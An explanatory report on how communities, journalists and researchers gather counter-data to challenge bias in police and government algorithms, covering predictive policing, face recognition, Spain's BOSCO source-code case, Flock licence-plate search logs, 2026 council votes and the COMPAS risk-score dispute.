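# Counter-data against police and government algorithms: how communities use evidence of bias to challenge authorities

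## What is counter-data, and what does it mean for a government algorithm to be biased?

Counter-data is information that people outside an institution, usually a branch of government, collect, obtain or reanalyse to dispute its official account. These people may be residents, campaigners, journalists or academics. Over the past two decades, police forces, welfare agencies and other public bodies have bought or built software that helps them decide where to send patrols, whom to treat as a suspect and which benefit claims to investigate. Opponents have used counter-data to argue that this software treats some groups worse than others. Their campaigns raise three easily confused questions: whether anyone showed a bias, whether the authority stopped using the system, and whether it stopped because of the evidence of bias. An authority can accept that a system is biased and keep it, or drop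 it because it costs too much.

Counter-data is older than the algorithms it is now used to challenge, and one clear example involves no algorithm. In 2014 surveyors recorded the vacant properties in English Avenue and Vine City, two neighbourhoods on the west side of Atlanta, so that local organisations could use the results against gentrification. According to Olojo (2024), in *Counterdata*, members of the Westside Atlanta Land Trust, a group that wanted to bring land into community ownership, lived in the area and could see that the survey had missed many abandoned buildings. They made their own survey, noted how much back tax the owner of each property owed, and marked the properties with tax debts as possible sites for the trust. *Repertoires of Contention* (Johnson-Zafiris, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the activists then used their parcel data to start requests for the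 transfer of deeds. The trust had bought ten properties by the time of *Westside Group*, a report by the city's public radio station, WABE, but we can't tell from that total how many of the purchases began with the survey.

Deaths are harder to count than abandoned houses, which two people standing on the same street will mostly agree about. After a police officer killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black 18-year-old, in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, it emerged that nobody knew how many people the police killed in the United States each year. Five doctoral students at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to find the number for Los Angeles County. Their paper, *The Police Officer Involved Homicides Database Project* (Currie, Paris and colleagues, 2015), lists seven databases with partial data. Federal agencies ran most of them, the *Los Angeles Times* ran one, and one was Fatal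 Encounters, a website on which D. Brian Burghart gathered reports from the public. The students could not merge the databases because each used its own codes. For 2012, the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Report listed 33 killings by police in the county and the newspaper listed 39. The students believed the authorities had failed to report the six extra cases, and planned a public event to track them down.

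About fifty people came on Valentine's Day 2015 and split into three teams. The team that compared databases thought the FBI's records and the newspaper's were inconsistent in about half of the reports, differing on victims' ages and on dates and places (Daily Bruin, *‘Hackathon on Police Brutality Data’ shows inconsistency in reports*, 2015). A second team searched social media and said it had found killings that the authorities had not reported. According to the organisers' own account, *Bad Data* (Society for Cultural Anthropology), participants also began to ask whether the datasets counted the same thing at all. The FBI counted only killings that the authorities had ruled justified, and it did not require every state or police department to send figures. The newspaper's category was wider. The gap of six could therefore contain cases that police had left out, cases that fell outside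 the FBI's definition, or some of each, and the totals alone cannot show which. Pasquetto, Pierre and Paris (2016) concluded in *Critical Civic Data* that many of the gaps came from the different ways in which agencies and activists named and classified these deaths.

Still, the federal undercount was real. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Police homicides in the United States* compares FBI and Bureau of Justice Statistics figures with those of Fatal Encounters and attributes the shortfall to police departments that send no data and others that leave incidents out. The comparison depends partly on definitions, because Currie and colleagues describe Fatal Encounters as a record of deaths "through police interaction", which is arguably broader than homicide. But the FBI's director, James Comey, conceded the basic point in October 2016, when he told police chiefs that Americans "actually have no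 idea" how often officers use force they should not.

### Where the idea comes from

Olojo begins the history with Ida B. Wells, a journalist who investigated lynching in the late nineteenth century. The *Chicago Tribune* printed lynching figures every year, with the race of each victim and the alleged offence, but did not add them up by race. In *The Red Record*, Wells totalled the deaths by race and also by accusation, to challenge the common belief that lynching was a punishment for rape. Much of her evidence came from a white-owned newspaper, which made it hard for white readers to dismiss. For the Paris exhibition of 1900, the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois supervised a set of charts, now known as his data portraits, on the progress of formerly enslaved people and their descendants. He was responding to a general belief about Black Americans more than to any particular official table,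 so the charts fit the definition of counter-data only loosely.

Academics came to the subject much later and gave it several names. In *Statactivism* (2014), Bruno, Didier and Vitale coined that word for social movements' use of statistics, and distinguished using numbers to denounce a state of affairs from using them to make a new group visible. Currie, Paris and Donovan, in *What difference do data make?* (2019), give the French example of the *intellos précaires*, people with higher degrees and no stable job, who could make collective demands once they had established themselves as a category. In *Numbers will not save us* (2021), Crooks and Currie worry that such work makes communities document harms the state already knows about. They also distinguish activists who reuse official statistics from those who produce their own. The Atlanta residents produced their own statistics, while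 Wells did both.

The term "counter-data" came out of geography. Maps have long helped states to claim land, and in the 1990s Nancy Peluso wrote about villagers in Kalimantan, Indonesia, who mapped their forests to defend their customary use of them. Geographers called this counter-mapping. In 2014 Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher applied the idea to data in *What does a critical data studies look like*, an essay for Society and Space, where they asked what "counter-data actions" were possible and which were already happening. When the Los Angeles organisers wrote up their event in 2016, they defined these as "acts of resistance to politically dominant datasets", and their paper has often been cited since.

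Catherine D'Ignazio distinguishes missing data from counter-data in her research on activists who count killings of women. D'Ignazio (2022) and her co-authors studied ten organisations in six countries where government figures on these killings were absent, incomplete, out of date or contested. Northeastern University's *Counting Feminicide with Catherine D’Ignazio* defines missing data as data that institutions neglect to collect despite political demands for them, and counter-data as what civil society produces to fill that gap or to challenge existing figures. Activists have to persuade people that their own number is sound and, where an official number exists, also explain why it is wrong.

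Writers still disagree about what counts as counter-data. Olojo reserves the term for data that help disadvantaged communities reclaim political power, which would exclude a newspaper's statistical investigation unless a community had some control over it. Johnson-Zafiris and colleagues quote a looser definition, in which people "intervene to contest the truth of a dataset and construct their own metrics". Disputes over government algorithms require the looser definition, since journalists and university researchers have done much of the work, often alongside residents. *Community-driven data science practices* (2026) describes one partnership in which mathematicians and activists analysed police data for organisers in Williamstown, a small town in Massachusetts. The partners published their tools, which residents of Rochester, New York, and Durham, North Carolina, extended for their own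 cities.

### The systems at issue

Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Place-based systems use records of past crimes to estimate the chance of new ones in each small area of a city, then give commanders a map or list of the areas with the highest estimates. Person-based systems rank individuals. From 2012, Chicago's police used one such system, the Strategic Subject List from the Illinois Institute of Technology. According to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024), it generated a "heat list" of likely perpetrators or victims of violent crime. A person could therefore attract police attention as a predicted victim.

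Face matching software, by contrast, compares a photograph, often a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces and returns those that resemble it closely enough. Its typical harm is a false positive, a match to the wrong person. Olojo cites a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, found high rates of false positives and racial bias in the face recognition that police use.

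Welfare and child protection agencies mostly use risk scores. A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely an outcome is, such as fraud in a benefit claim or harm to a child a neighbour has called about. The caseworker normally still decides, but the score affects which files they read first and how suspiciously they read them.

### How bias gets in

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically treats one group of people worse than others or gives them worse results. Because this definition concerns outcomes, a system can be biased even if its programmers aren't prejudiced, it has no variable for race, and it works exactly as designed. Bias can enter a system in at least four ways.

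The best-known source of bias is a skewed record. Police databases hold the offences that police know about, and police know more about the places they watch. This uneven attention to different areas or groups is called enforcement bias. In 2022 Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago published an algorithm that forecasts crime in the city, and acknowledged that unequal surveillance and reporting had probably distorted the logs on which they trained it. Ziosi and Pruss quote their warning that "no amount of scrubbing or clever statistical controls can reliably erase" such distortions. Welfare records have the same weakness. If investigators have spent years checking single mothers, the files will contain a lot of fraud by single mothers and little by anyone else.

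Bias can also enter through the choice of target, which is what the software learns to predict. Developers would like to predict crime or child abuse, but they have to train on something that an official recorded, such as an arrest or the removal of a child from home. Suppose that 10 per cent of people in each of two groups commit a certain offence, and that police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a fifth in the other. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will put the average risk at 5 per cent in the first group and 2 per cent in the second. The first group will appear two and a half times as dangerous, although both groups offend at the same rate. More data of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

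Then someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the agency acts. Imagine 1,000 honest claimants in each of two groups. At a threshold of 80, the software flags 20 honest people from one group and 10 from the other. The agency hires more investigators and lowers the threshold to 70, and now it flags 150 and 30. The false positive rate, which is the share of people flagged among those who should not be, has gone from 2 per cent against 1 per cent to 15 against 3. Nobody has touched the model. The person responsible is perhaps a manager with a staffing budget, who may have no idea that the choice affects the two groups differently. (Whether equal false positive rates are the right standard is a matter of dispute, because common measures of fairness can conflict.)

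Finally, staff may use the same output unevenly. A caseworker might ignore a high risk score for a family that seems respectable but act on the same score for one that doesn't. Officers sent to an area where an algorithm forecasts crime still choose whom to stop. Ziosi and Pruss describe how Chicago's police responded to alerts from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire, with intensive stops of people in the area. Even if the sensors identified gunfire perfectly, police could still stop the wrong people, so a test of the technology alone would miss the problem.

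### The feedback loop

Skewed records are worse than an ordinary error because a forecasting system can perpetuate the skew. The system sends patrols to places with more recorded crime, officers record what they see there, and the system uses those new entries to direct the next patrols.

If two districts each have 100 offences a month but past patrols favoured district A, the police database might have 60 offences for A and 40 for district B. There are ten patrols, and each will notice five offences a month wherever it goes. If commanders divide the patrols in proportion to the records, six go to A and record 30 offences, and four go to B and record 20. The totals are now 90 and 60, so A still has 60 per cent of recorded crime. It will keep that share for as long as the rule stands, because nothing in the procedure can reveal that the districts have the same amount of crime.

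Now suppose the commanders send eight patrols to whichever district the software ranks higher. In the first month, patrols record 40 offences in A and 10 in B, and the totals become 100 and 50. After a year they are 540 and 160, and A's share has risen to 77 per cent. It will level off near 80 per cent, because the database has turned into a record of where the patrols went. A manager who checks the software against each new month's records will find it accurate, because it predicted more recorded crime in A and A had more. Tests of accuracy that use the police's own data therefore cannot detect the loop.

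In real cities, the feedback loop should be strongest for offences that officers find themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary, which victims usually report. Public reporting dampens the loop, provided that people in both districts are equally willing to call the police. Enforcement bias also does not always mean more arrests in poor areas. Rotaru and colleagues found that when crime rose in Chicago's wealthier neighbourhoods, arrests rose too, while in poorer neighbourhoods arrest rates dropped although crime did not. They attributed this to stretched police resources and a preference for protecting richer districts. Showing a feedback loop in a particular city therefore requires measuring it, preferably with data that does not come from patrols. Ziosi and Pruss mention researchers who used civilian dashcam footage to see where police cars were.

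### Counter-data and official audits

An audit is a structured check of a system. Audits that authorities commission have a large advantage over counter-data because the auditors can in principle see the code, the training data, the threshold and the log of what staff did with each score. That access lets them test all four routes by which bias enters, which outsiders generally have to infer from results.

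Outsiders can choose their own question. An internal auditor may ask whether the forecasts match recorded crime, and in the two imaginary districts they would. A resident of district A is more likely to ask whether recorded crime matches the crime that actually happens. Outsiders also choose their own benchmark (the figure with which they compare a group's share, such as its share of the population) and decide whether to publish. In practice, official and outside work overlap. Campaigners quote official studies such as the federal one on face recognition, and Rotaru and colleagues offered their algorithm both to forecast crime and to help researchers audit the police for enforcement bias.

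Independent counts can be inaccurate too, and they need definitions as clear as those of official counts. They also need data that the authority often holds. The Los Angeles organisers sent freedom of information requests to local and regional police agencies before their event, but got no answer.

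## How do outsiders get evidence about a system they cannot inspect?

Most outsiders begin with a records request, a demand for official documents under a freedom of information or public records law. The Los Angeles organisers got no answer to theirs. A successful request can produce contracts, manuals, emails and sometimes raw data, but only if they already exist. If a police force never compared its software's results across neighbourhoods, it has no comparison to release. The officials who hold the documents also initially decide what the law allows them to withhold. Requesters who disagree can appeal or sue, as other campaigners in Los Angeles did to get records on predictive policing.

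*Obtaining, Organizing, and Opening Police Misconduct Data* (2023), which the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers helped to publish, describes a 2021 meeting of organisers, journalists, lawyers and researchers who collect police data in the United States. According to the report, police departments choose what to release and resist requests for the rest. Lawsuits do not always help the public, because judges regularly place protective orders on what the police hand over, which prevent the lawyers in the case from publishing it. Several states had recently passed laws opening their files of complaints against officers, and there were already attempts to reverse parts of those laws. Most of the participants were critics of the police, and a police records officer would presumably have talked more about privacy and workload.

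### A right to the source code

In 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, went further and asked for the source code of a government computer program called BOSCO, along with its technical specification and test results. Electricity suppliers in Spain use BOSCO to check which vulnerable households qualify for a discount on their bills. Errors in its configuration affected thousands of vulnerable people. Civio sent its request to the ministry in charge of the program.

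In February 2019 Spain's national transparency council granted Civio the specification and the test results but not the code, according to the Supreme Court judgment that eventually settled the matter (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The code matters because a specification describes what a program should do, and tests cover only the cases the testers thought of. If a programmer has misread the law, the mistake will be in the code.

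Civio sued and lost in 2021, then lost its appeal in April 2024, and both courts ordered it to pay costs. The judges' main reasons were that the state has intellectual property in its software, just as a company does, and that releasing the code could expose personal data. A government IT official had warned that an attacker could study the code for an unknown flaw and use it to reach tax and social security records, or data on applicants' disabilities and on victims of gender violence. The appeal court also accepted the government lawyer's argument that BOSCO was only a tool and that anyone refused the discount could still challenge the refusal in court. A widow can challenge her own refusal this way, but she cannot know whether the program has made the same mistake about thousands of other widows.

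Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) called intellectual property an "excuse" for hiding how programs decide on people's rights. At the hearing in July 2025, the foundation offered as a fallback to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could check whether the legal criteria were there. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the appeal and found that the ministry should provide the source code. According to a legal publisher's summary of Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), the court treated access to public information as a constitutional right that a person can enforce against the administration. OBSERVACOM's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* reads the ruling more broadly, as barring the state from using intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny. However, the judgment's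 own summary describes a weighing of interests, so officials could still argue that the balance is different for a more sensitive system. The state also owned the intellectual property in BOSCO. Where a private company owns the software, a court would have to weigh that company's trade secrets too, and the authority may not even have a copy of the code.

Civio won nearly seven years after it first complained to the transparency council, but at the end of 2025 it reported that it still did not have the code.

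Outsiders would also learn less from the source code of many of the systems in this report. BOSCO checks applications against rules, so a programmer can compare its code with the statute. But when a computer has learned a risk score from past cases, the code is often generic and the score depends on numbers set during training. An outsider needs those numbers, which journalists obtained for Rotterdam's welfare fraud score, and preferably the training data.

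### Testing a product from outside

When a company sells its software openly, outsiders can test it without the authority's cooperation. They give it inputs whose correct answers they know and compare its errors between groups. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, bought access to Rekognition, Amazon's face matching service, and compared photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. People of colour made up about a fifth of Congress and nearly 40 per cent of the false matches.

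Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, and that it recommended a much higher one to police. A higher threshold would have removed some of the 28 matches and perhaps all of them. With so few errors, chance could also account for part of the racial gap. But Amazon's answer depended on police following its recommendation, and the ACLU could not check whether they did. Outside tests usually have this weakness, because they show how a product can behave, while the authority may use a different version, photographs or threshold. Outsiders also cannot run such tests on software that a vendor sells only to police, or that an agency builds for itself.

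### Watching from the street

Outsiders can also measure what happens around the software without inspecting it. American police departments often publish data on stops and arrests but rarely on where they send their officers, which is the data that anyone looking for enforcement bias needs most.

*Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data* (Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) estimated where police were deployed in New York, using 24.8 million images taken by taxi and ride-hailing drivers' dashboard cameras between March and November 2020. Paid annotators marked the police vehicles in 15,250 of the images, and the researchers used these and further examples to train a model that detects police vehicles. They tested it on 20,000 random images, 239 of which contained a police vehicle. The model reached an average precision of 0.82 out of a maximum of 1, a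 score that both missed vehicles and false alarms reduce. Across the whole collection, it found police vehicles in 233,596 images.

A simple count of those images would mostly have measured where taxis go, so the researchers worked area by area. They divided the city into census areas of between a few hundred and a couple of thousand people. For each area they estimated the share of images with a police vehicle, and they adjusted that share for the model's known error rates. Then they averaged the shares for each racial group according to where its members live:

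*chance of seeing a police vehicle for a group = the sum, over all areas, of (share of the group living in the area × share of the area's images with a police vehicle)*

If 80 per cent of a group lives in areas where 2 per cent of images contain a police car, and the other 20 per cent lives where 1 per cent do, the group's weighted average is 1.8 per cent. This is an estimate of how often its members would see a police car when out on a street near home.

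For their main results the researchers used only the images from October 2020 onwards, which covered the city much more evenly. In residential areas, police deployment was 1.08 times the city average for Black and Hispanic New Yorkers, 0.95 for white residents and 0.81 for Asian residents, a gap of about 14 per cent between Black and white residents. The differences by income were larger, with deployment at 1.19 times the average in the poorest quarter of areas and 0.91 in the richest. But police vehicles were also common in Manhattan's business districts. When the researchers included commercial areas, the richest quarter had the most police, and the gap between the highest and lowest racial groups narrowed from 34 per cent to 19.

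Franchi and colleagues chose not to adjust for crime, arguing that unequal deployment distorts arrest data whatever the reason for it. That is right if the question is whether the police data are skewed, but it is less useful against a police chief who says that patrols go where people call for help. The method also misses officers in unmarked cars and on foot. The researchers tried to detect those on foot, but the annotators kept confusing them with construction workers and cyclists in reflective vests. The images come from the first year of the pandemic, when policing was unusual.

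*Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) later filled some of these gaps. It used anonymised data to follow the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Police spent 0.36 per cent more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, so a neighbourhood where 60 per cent of residents are Black would get roughly a fifth more police time than one where 10 per cent are. The disparity remained after the researchers adjusted for population density, income and crime-driven demand for policing. This makes the police chief's answer harder to defend, though the finding still depends on how well the study measured crime.

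Both studies measured a skew that would affect any algorithm trained on arrests, but neither tested an algorithm. They used data that the police had no part in recording. Franchi spent six months tuning the model and said in Gothamist's *NYPD does not report where it deploys police* that none of this work would have been necessary if the police had released the figures.

Observation from the street tends to undercount. *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) used street-level photographs to estimate the number of surveillance cameras in 16 cities. Its estimate for New York was 10,100, while the police there reportedly had access to 18,000. The estimate left out indoor cameras and outdoor ones that no passing car had photographed.

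### Counting arrests in Brazil

O Panóptico, a project of the Centre for Studies on Security and Citizenship (CESeC) in Rio de Janeiro, has monitored police use of facial recognition since 2019. The systems scan faces in public places and alert officers when one resembles someone on a list, usually of wanted people. According to its *Metodologia de monitoramento*, the project draws on news sites, official gazettes, government transparency portals, social media and information requests. It also takes reports from the public through an online form and adds them once researchers have validated them.

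The researchers counted arrests reported in the press and in police announcements. They found 184 in 2019, and more than 90 per cent of the people arrested were Black, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. They found 509 between 2019 and 2022. Pablo Nunes, the centre's coordinator, said the true number was much higher than the project could monitor.

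The 90 per cent figure should be read with caution because the researchers could not learn every person's race, and police forces choose which arrests to announce. Brazilian statistics usually group people who identify as black or brown together as *negros*, who made up about 56 per cent of the national population in the 2022 census but about 80 per cent of Bahia's. The national share is too low a benchmark because many of the arrests were in Bahia. Brasil de Fato reported a count of 151 arrests between June and October 2019, of which 51.7 per cent were in that state. Even Bahia's share of *negros* is below 90 per cent, however, and more than a third of the arrests were in Rio de Janeiro, where the share is much lower.

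The count also doesn't show where the bias comes from. If courts issue most of their warrants against young Black men, police using a system that recognises every face correctly will still arrest mostly young Black men. To show that the software is worse at recognising Black people, the researchers would need data on false alerts, which police forces have little reason to publish. A 2025 report by CESeC and the federal public defender's office came closer to providing this evidence. It found that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil resulted from misidentifications, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025).

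The same article describes a Black man named Bastos, who complained on social media about his treatment after facial recognition wrongly identified him in the state of Sergipe. The complaint attracted so much attention that the state government suspended the technology. O Panóptico's national count of facial recognition projects had no comparable effect. The count stood at 195 or more when Rápido no Ar wrote about it, and had reached 442 by September 2025. Nunes estimated in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas* that these projects could watch 87 million people.

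### Flock's search logs

Sometimes the authority has already collected the evidence itself. Many systems log each use so that supervisors can check on staff, and the log may be open to a records request. The largest body of counter-data from such logs concerns Flock Safety, an American company that supplies automated licence plate readers. Its cameras photograph every passing car and record the plate, colour, make, time and place, which police can then search.

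A police force that buys Flock's cameras can share them with others, so an officer in Texas may search cameras in Illinois. The software prompts the officer to enter a reason or a case number. Each force can run a "Network Audit", which lists every agency's searches of its cameras. The log of one small force therefore contains searches by officers from all over the country. If a town in Illinois releases its log, a requester can see searches by police in Dallas or Houston without getting records from those cities.

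Activist researchers requested the Network Audit of the town, Danville, and gave the data to 404 Media, a technology news outlet. The researchers have stayed anonymous because they fear reprisals, according to The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE*. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local police were searching Flock on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide* reports more than 4,000 immigration-related searches between June 2024 and early May 2025. Illinois law prohibits using plate data for immigration enforcement.

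Others then sent their own requests. Data from three police departments showed that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency, regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One of the departments told 404 Media it had not realized it was sharing with the agency. Logs from six Texas school districts contained far more searches by police in other states than by the districts themselves, according to Piedmont Exedra's *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, assembled the largest collection. Its *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* draws on more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Police in Lubbock,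 Texas, for example, ran two searches across 5,966 networks and gave the reason as "protest veh."

### Searches with ethnic slurs

The clearest evidence of discrimination in the logs concerns Romani people. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had entered "roma" or an ethnic slur as the reason for a search, hundreds of times in all between June 2024 and October 2025. Many entries mentioned no crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, entered the slur six times while using a feature that finds vehicles travelling together. EFF's count is lower because it generally left out searches that used "Romanian", although it thought many of those were biased too, and because it removed one agency that had explained the word was a person's name.

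Five police forces replied to EFF in detail. The Lake County sheriff's office in Illinois said it did not condone the language and would look into the matter. Palos Heights, also in Illinois, said its searches, more than two dozen, all belonged to one investigation into suspected contracting fraud, but accepted that the wording was inappropriate. Sacramento said the entry "reflected an investigative lead, not a disparaging reference". Irvine, California, said its searches concerned a series of organised thefts. Fairfax County, Virginia, with more than 150 searches, defended the practice, saying its detectives had to use the exact terms already attached to a case to retrieve information. That might explain a search of case files, but it is less convincing for Flock, where the officer is looking for a vehicle and the reason entered only notes the purpose of the search.

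The replies show that one investigation can generate dozens of searches, so hundreds of log entries might represent far fewer cases. The entries show how officers described the people they were looking for, and a force that records "roma" as a reason is treating ethnicity as grounds for suspicion. They do not show whom the police then stopped, whether Romani drivers came under suspicion more often than others who behaved the same way, or how accurate the cameras are. The bias here is in how officers use the system, as it was in the police stops that followed ShotSpotter alerts in Chicago.

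EFF also cites figures from Oak Park, Illinois, where 84 per cent of drivers police stopped in Flock-related traffic incidents were Black, compared with 19 per cent of residents. These figures come closer to measuring how police treat people. But Oak Park borders Chicago, and many drivers who pass its cameras live elsewhere, so its resident population is a questionable benchmark.

EFF's *More License Plate Reader Mission Creep* (2026) describes officers in Buford, Georgia, looking up families' cars to check whether the families lived in the school district, sometimes searching more than 5,800 networks. A school spokesperson defended this as a way to prevent "residency fraud" in a highly sought-after district.

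### Flock's answer

Flock mainly answers that each police force owns its data and decides who to share it with, according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety defends local control as ICE reportedly uses ALPR data*. After the revelations about the border agency, the company said it had paused all its federal pilot schemes. It also introduced safeguards to make it easier for police forces to keep their data from federal agencies, and said on its website that it does not work with ICE.

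ICE can still benefit even if this is true, because a local officer with a Flock account can run the search. According to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*, thousands of agencies were still sharing their cameras with Florida's wildlife police at the end of January 2026, after the safeguards were in place. Flock's cameras can also compare each passing plate with FBI lists of wanted vehicles, and in June 2026 EFF reported that one of these lists targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. Search logs probably miss these matches, because they happen automatically, without an officer running a search or typing a reason. Flock told EFF that local agencies add and remove plates on the FBI's lists.

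### Three council votes in 2026

In August, September and November 2026, councils in Lansing, Albany and San Diego voted against licence plate readers. All three had heard evidence or arguments about who the cameras harm. Racial or ethnic bias was a minor reason for each vote.

Lansing, the capital of Michigan, had 26 Flock cameras. On 24 August its council voted on a resolution from the councillor Ryan Kost that called on the city administration and the police to end their contracts but did not itself end them. Newman (2026), in *DeFlock Lansing coalition wins vote on removing police spy cameras*, covered the meeting for People's World, a left-wing paper that plainly supported the campaign. The police chief, Robert Backus, said that Lansing had stopped sharing its data in 2024. Kost produced a 2025 letter from the police in Pittsboro, North Carolina, that described Lansing as having an access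 relationship with "search enabled". Records requests around the country had also turned up a 2025 hit for Kost's number plate in Johnson County, Kansas. Backus repeated that the sharing had ended and suggested that Flock might be responsible.

Kost's counter-data was effective because he used other towns' records to dispute his own police force's account, but it concerned data sharing, not race. Another councillor, Deyanira Nevarez Martinez, raised race by saying that the cameras stood disproportionately in communities of colour. Backus answered that the police put them where traffic was heaviest. Both statements could be correct if the busiest roads run through those neighbourhoods. Most of the residents who spoke were worried about hackers, the federal government and officers stalking former partners, and Kost said he was concerned that someone eventually breaks any policy.

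In Albany, a small city near San Francisco, the city's agreement with Flock was about to expire. On 8 September the council rejected a replacement contract with Motorola that would have cut the number of cameras from 34 to 24. Aleksey (2026) reported in *Flock is out* that four members voted against the contract and one abstained and asked for more data. The police chief, Greg Galliano, said that the cameras had helped to solve hit-and-runs and burglaries and that California's rules were among the strictest in the country.

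Race was more prominent here than in the other two cities. Robin López, a council member and the city's first Latino mayor, asked which of his colleagues had "lived in Black and brown skin" and said another agency using Flock had wrongly run his plate as a stolen car. He spoke from experience and gave no count of who was searched or stopped. John Miki, who wanted the police to have good tools, voted no because residents did not trust the companies or the outside agencies that might get the data. The public comments were mainly about immigration enforcement and tracking.

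San Diego's decision was the largest and most abrupt. The city began using plate readers on 500 streetlight cameras in 2024. Outside agencies, including ICE and the Border Patrol, searched the data nearly 13,000 times before the police noticed and closed the access, according to The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026). The council still voted 5–3 to keep the system in December 2025, and a majority voted to continue the contract in mid-2026. In October 2026 one supporter, Stephen Whitburn, changed his mind, saying people feared the cameras were helping the Trump administration's immigration crackdown.

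On 12 November, the news site Voice of San Diego reported that police investigators had searched the plate data for one of their own officers and for a domestic violence victim they suspected he was having a sexual relationship with. The police said their policy allowed such searches and that they had used the readers in six misconduct investigations. Raul Campillo, another councillor who had supported the cameras, withdrew his support the same day. The mayor, Todd Gloria, had said in October that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals", but he now promised not to veto their removal and said that Flock and the city's use of it had "clearly lost public trust". These statements come from a report by the public broadcaster KPBS, reposted by PANA, an immigrant organisation that had campaigned against the cameras, as *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of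 Flock* (2026). On 16 November, five months after the vote to continue, the council voted 7–0 to end the programme, with two members absent.

PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), which reproduces a San Diego Union-Tribune article, traces the coalition behind the campaign to an earlier fight over streetlight cameras, which the city switched off in 2020. The outside searches were already known when the council last voted to continue, but they had not been enough to end the program. Fear of immigration enforcement, and then a scandal about a single misuse, moved the final votes. KPBS's summary in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) mentions "concerns around privacy and abuse by law enforcement".

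Immigration enforcement falls mainly on particular ethnic groups, so a vote about ICE is partly about unequal harm. But none of the three councils acted on a measurement showing that the cameras or their users treated one group worse than another. The three cities are also cases where opponents won, while thousands of police forces still use Flock.

### How the logs could become less useful

Publicity can change what police write in their records. After EFF contacted the Irvine police about the word "roma", a representative said that officers could "use a case number or use a different term". Sacramento reminded its staff to be careful about how they document their reasons. If every force did this, the offensive entries would disappear from the logs whether or not officers stopped targeting Romani people. A case number is arguably better for a supervisor, who can open the file and check whether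 the search was justified, but it is worse for outsiders, who usually cannot see the file and so cannot tell why the officer searched.

Police forces can get the same result by redacting the column of reasons before they release a log, so that the requester learns only how many searches there were. In New York, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a privacy group, and the civil rights organisation LatinoJustice PRLDEF published a report on police searches for ICE and asked for a state law requiring full documentation of every search. They also want police to delete plate data after 48 hours unless a warrant or a case requires them. The 48-hour limit protects drivers and is compatible with full documentation as long as police keep the search log, which people need to find out who searched for them.

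A lack of money also limits how much evidence emerges. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate 'Immigration Protest' With AI-Camera System* found California police illegally sharing license plate data with other states. The article includes an appeal for donations because reporting from public records "can be expensive".

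## What do the numbers prove, and how can they be disputed?

The most studied dispute over a government risk score began in Broward County, Florida, where officials use a commercial program called COMPAS to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the model secret, so outsiders have had to argue from its results. In 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, compared the scores with what the defendants went on to do and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

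Journalists requested the scores under Florida's strong open-records laws, and the sheriff's office released those of all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 scores from before trial and looked for those people in the county's online court records. They counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated medium and high scores, meaning 5 or more, as predictions of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's own guide, supervision agencies took more interest in these than in low scores.

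The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants. These are the figures for the Black and white defendants among them:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, score of 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, score of 4 or less | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, score of 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, score of 4 or less | 990 | 1,139 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a score of 5 or more, which is a false positive rate of 45 per cent. For white defendants the rate was 23 per cent. Among defendants with a new arrest, 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants, so this opposite error favoured white defendants.

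Northpointe used the same data to calculate a different figure, the share of defendants with higher scores whom police had arrested again. This was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white ones, so a higher score meant much the same for both. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased.

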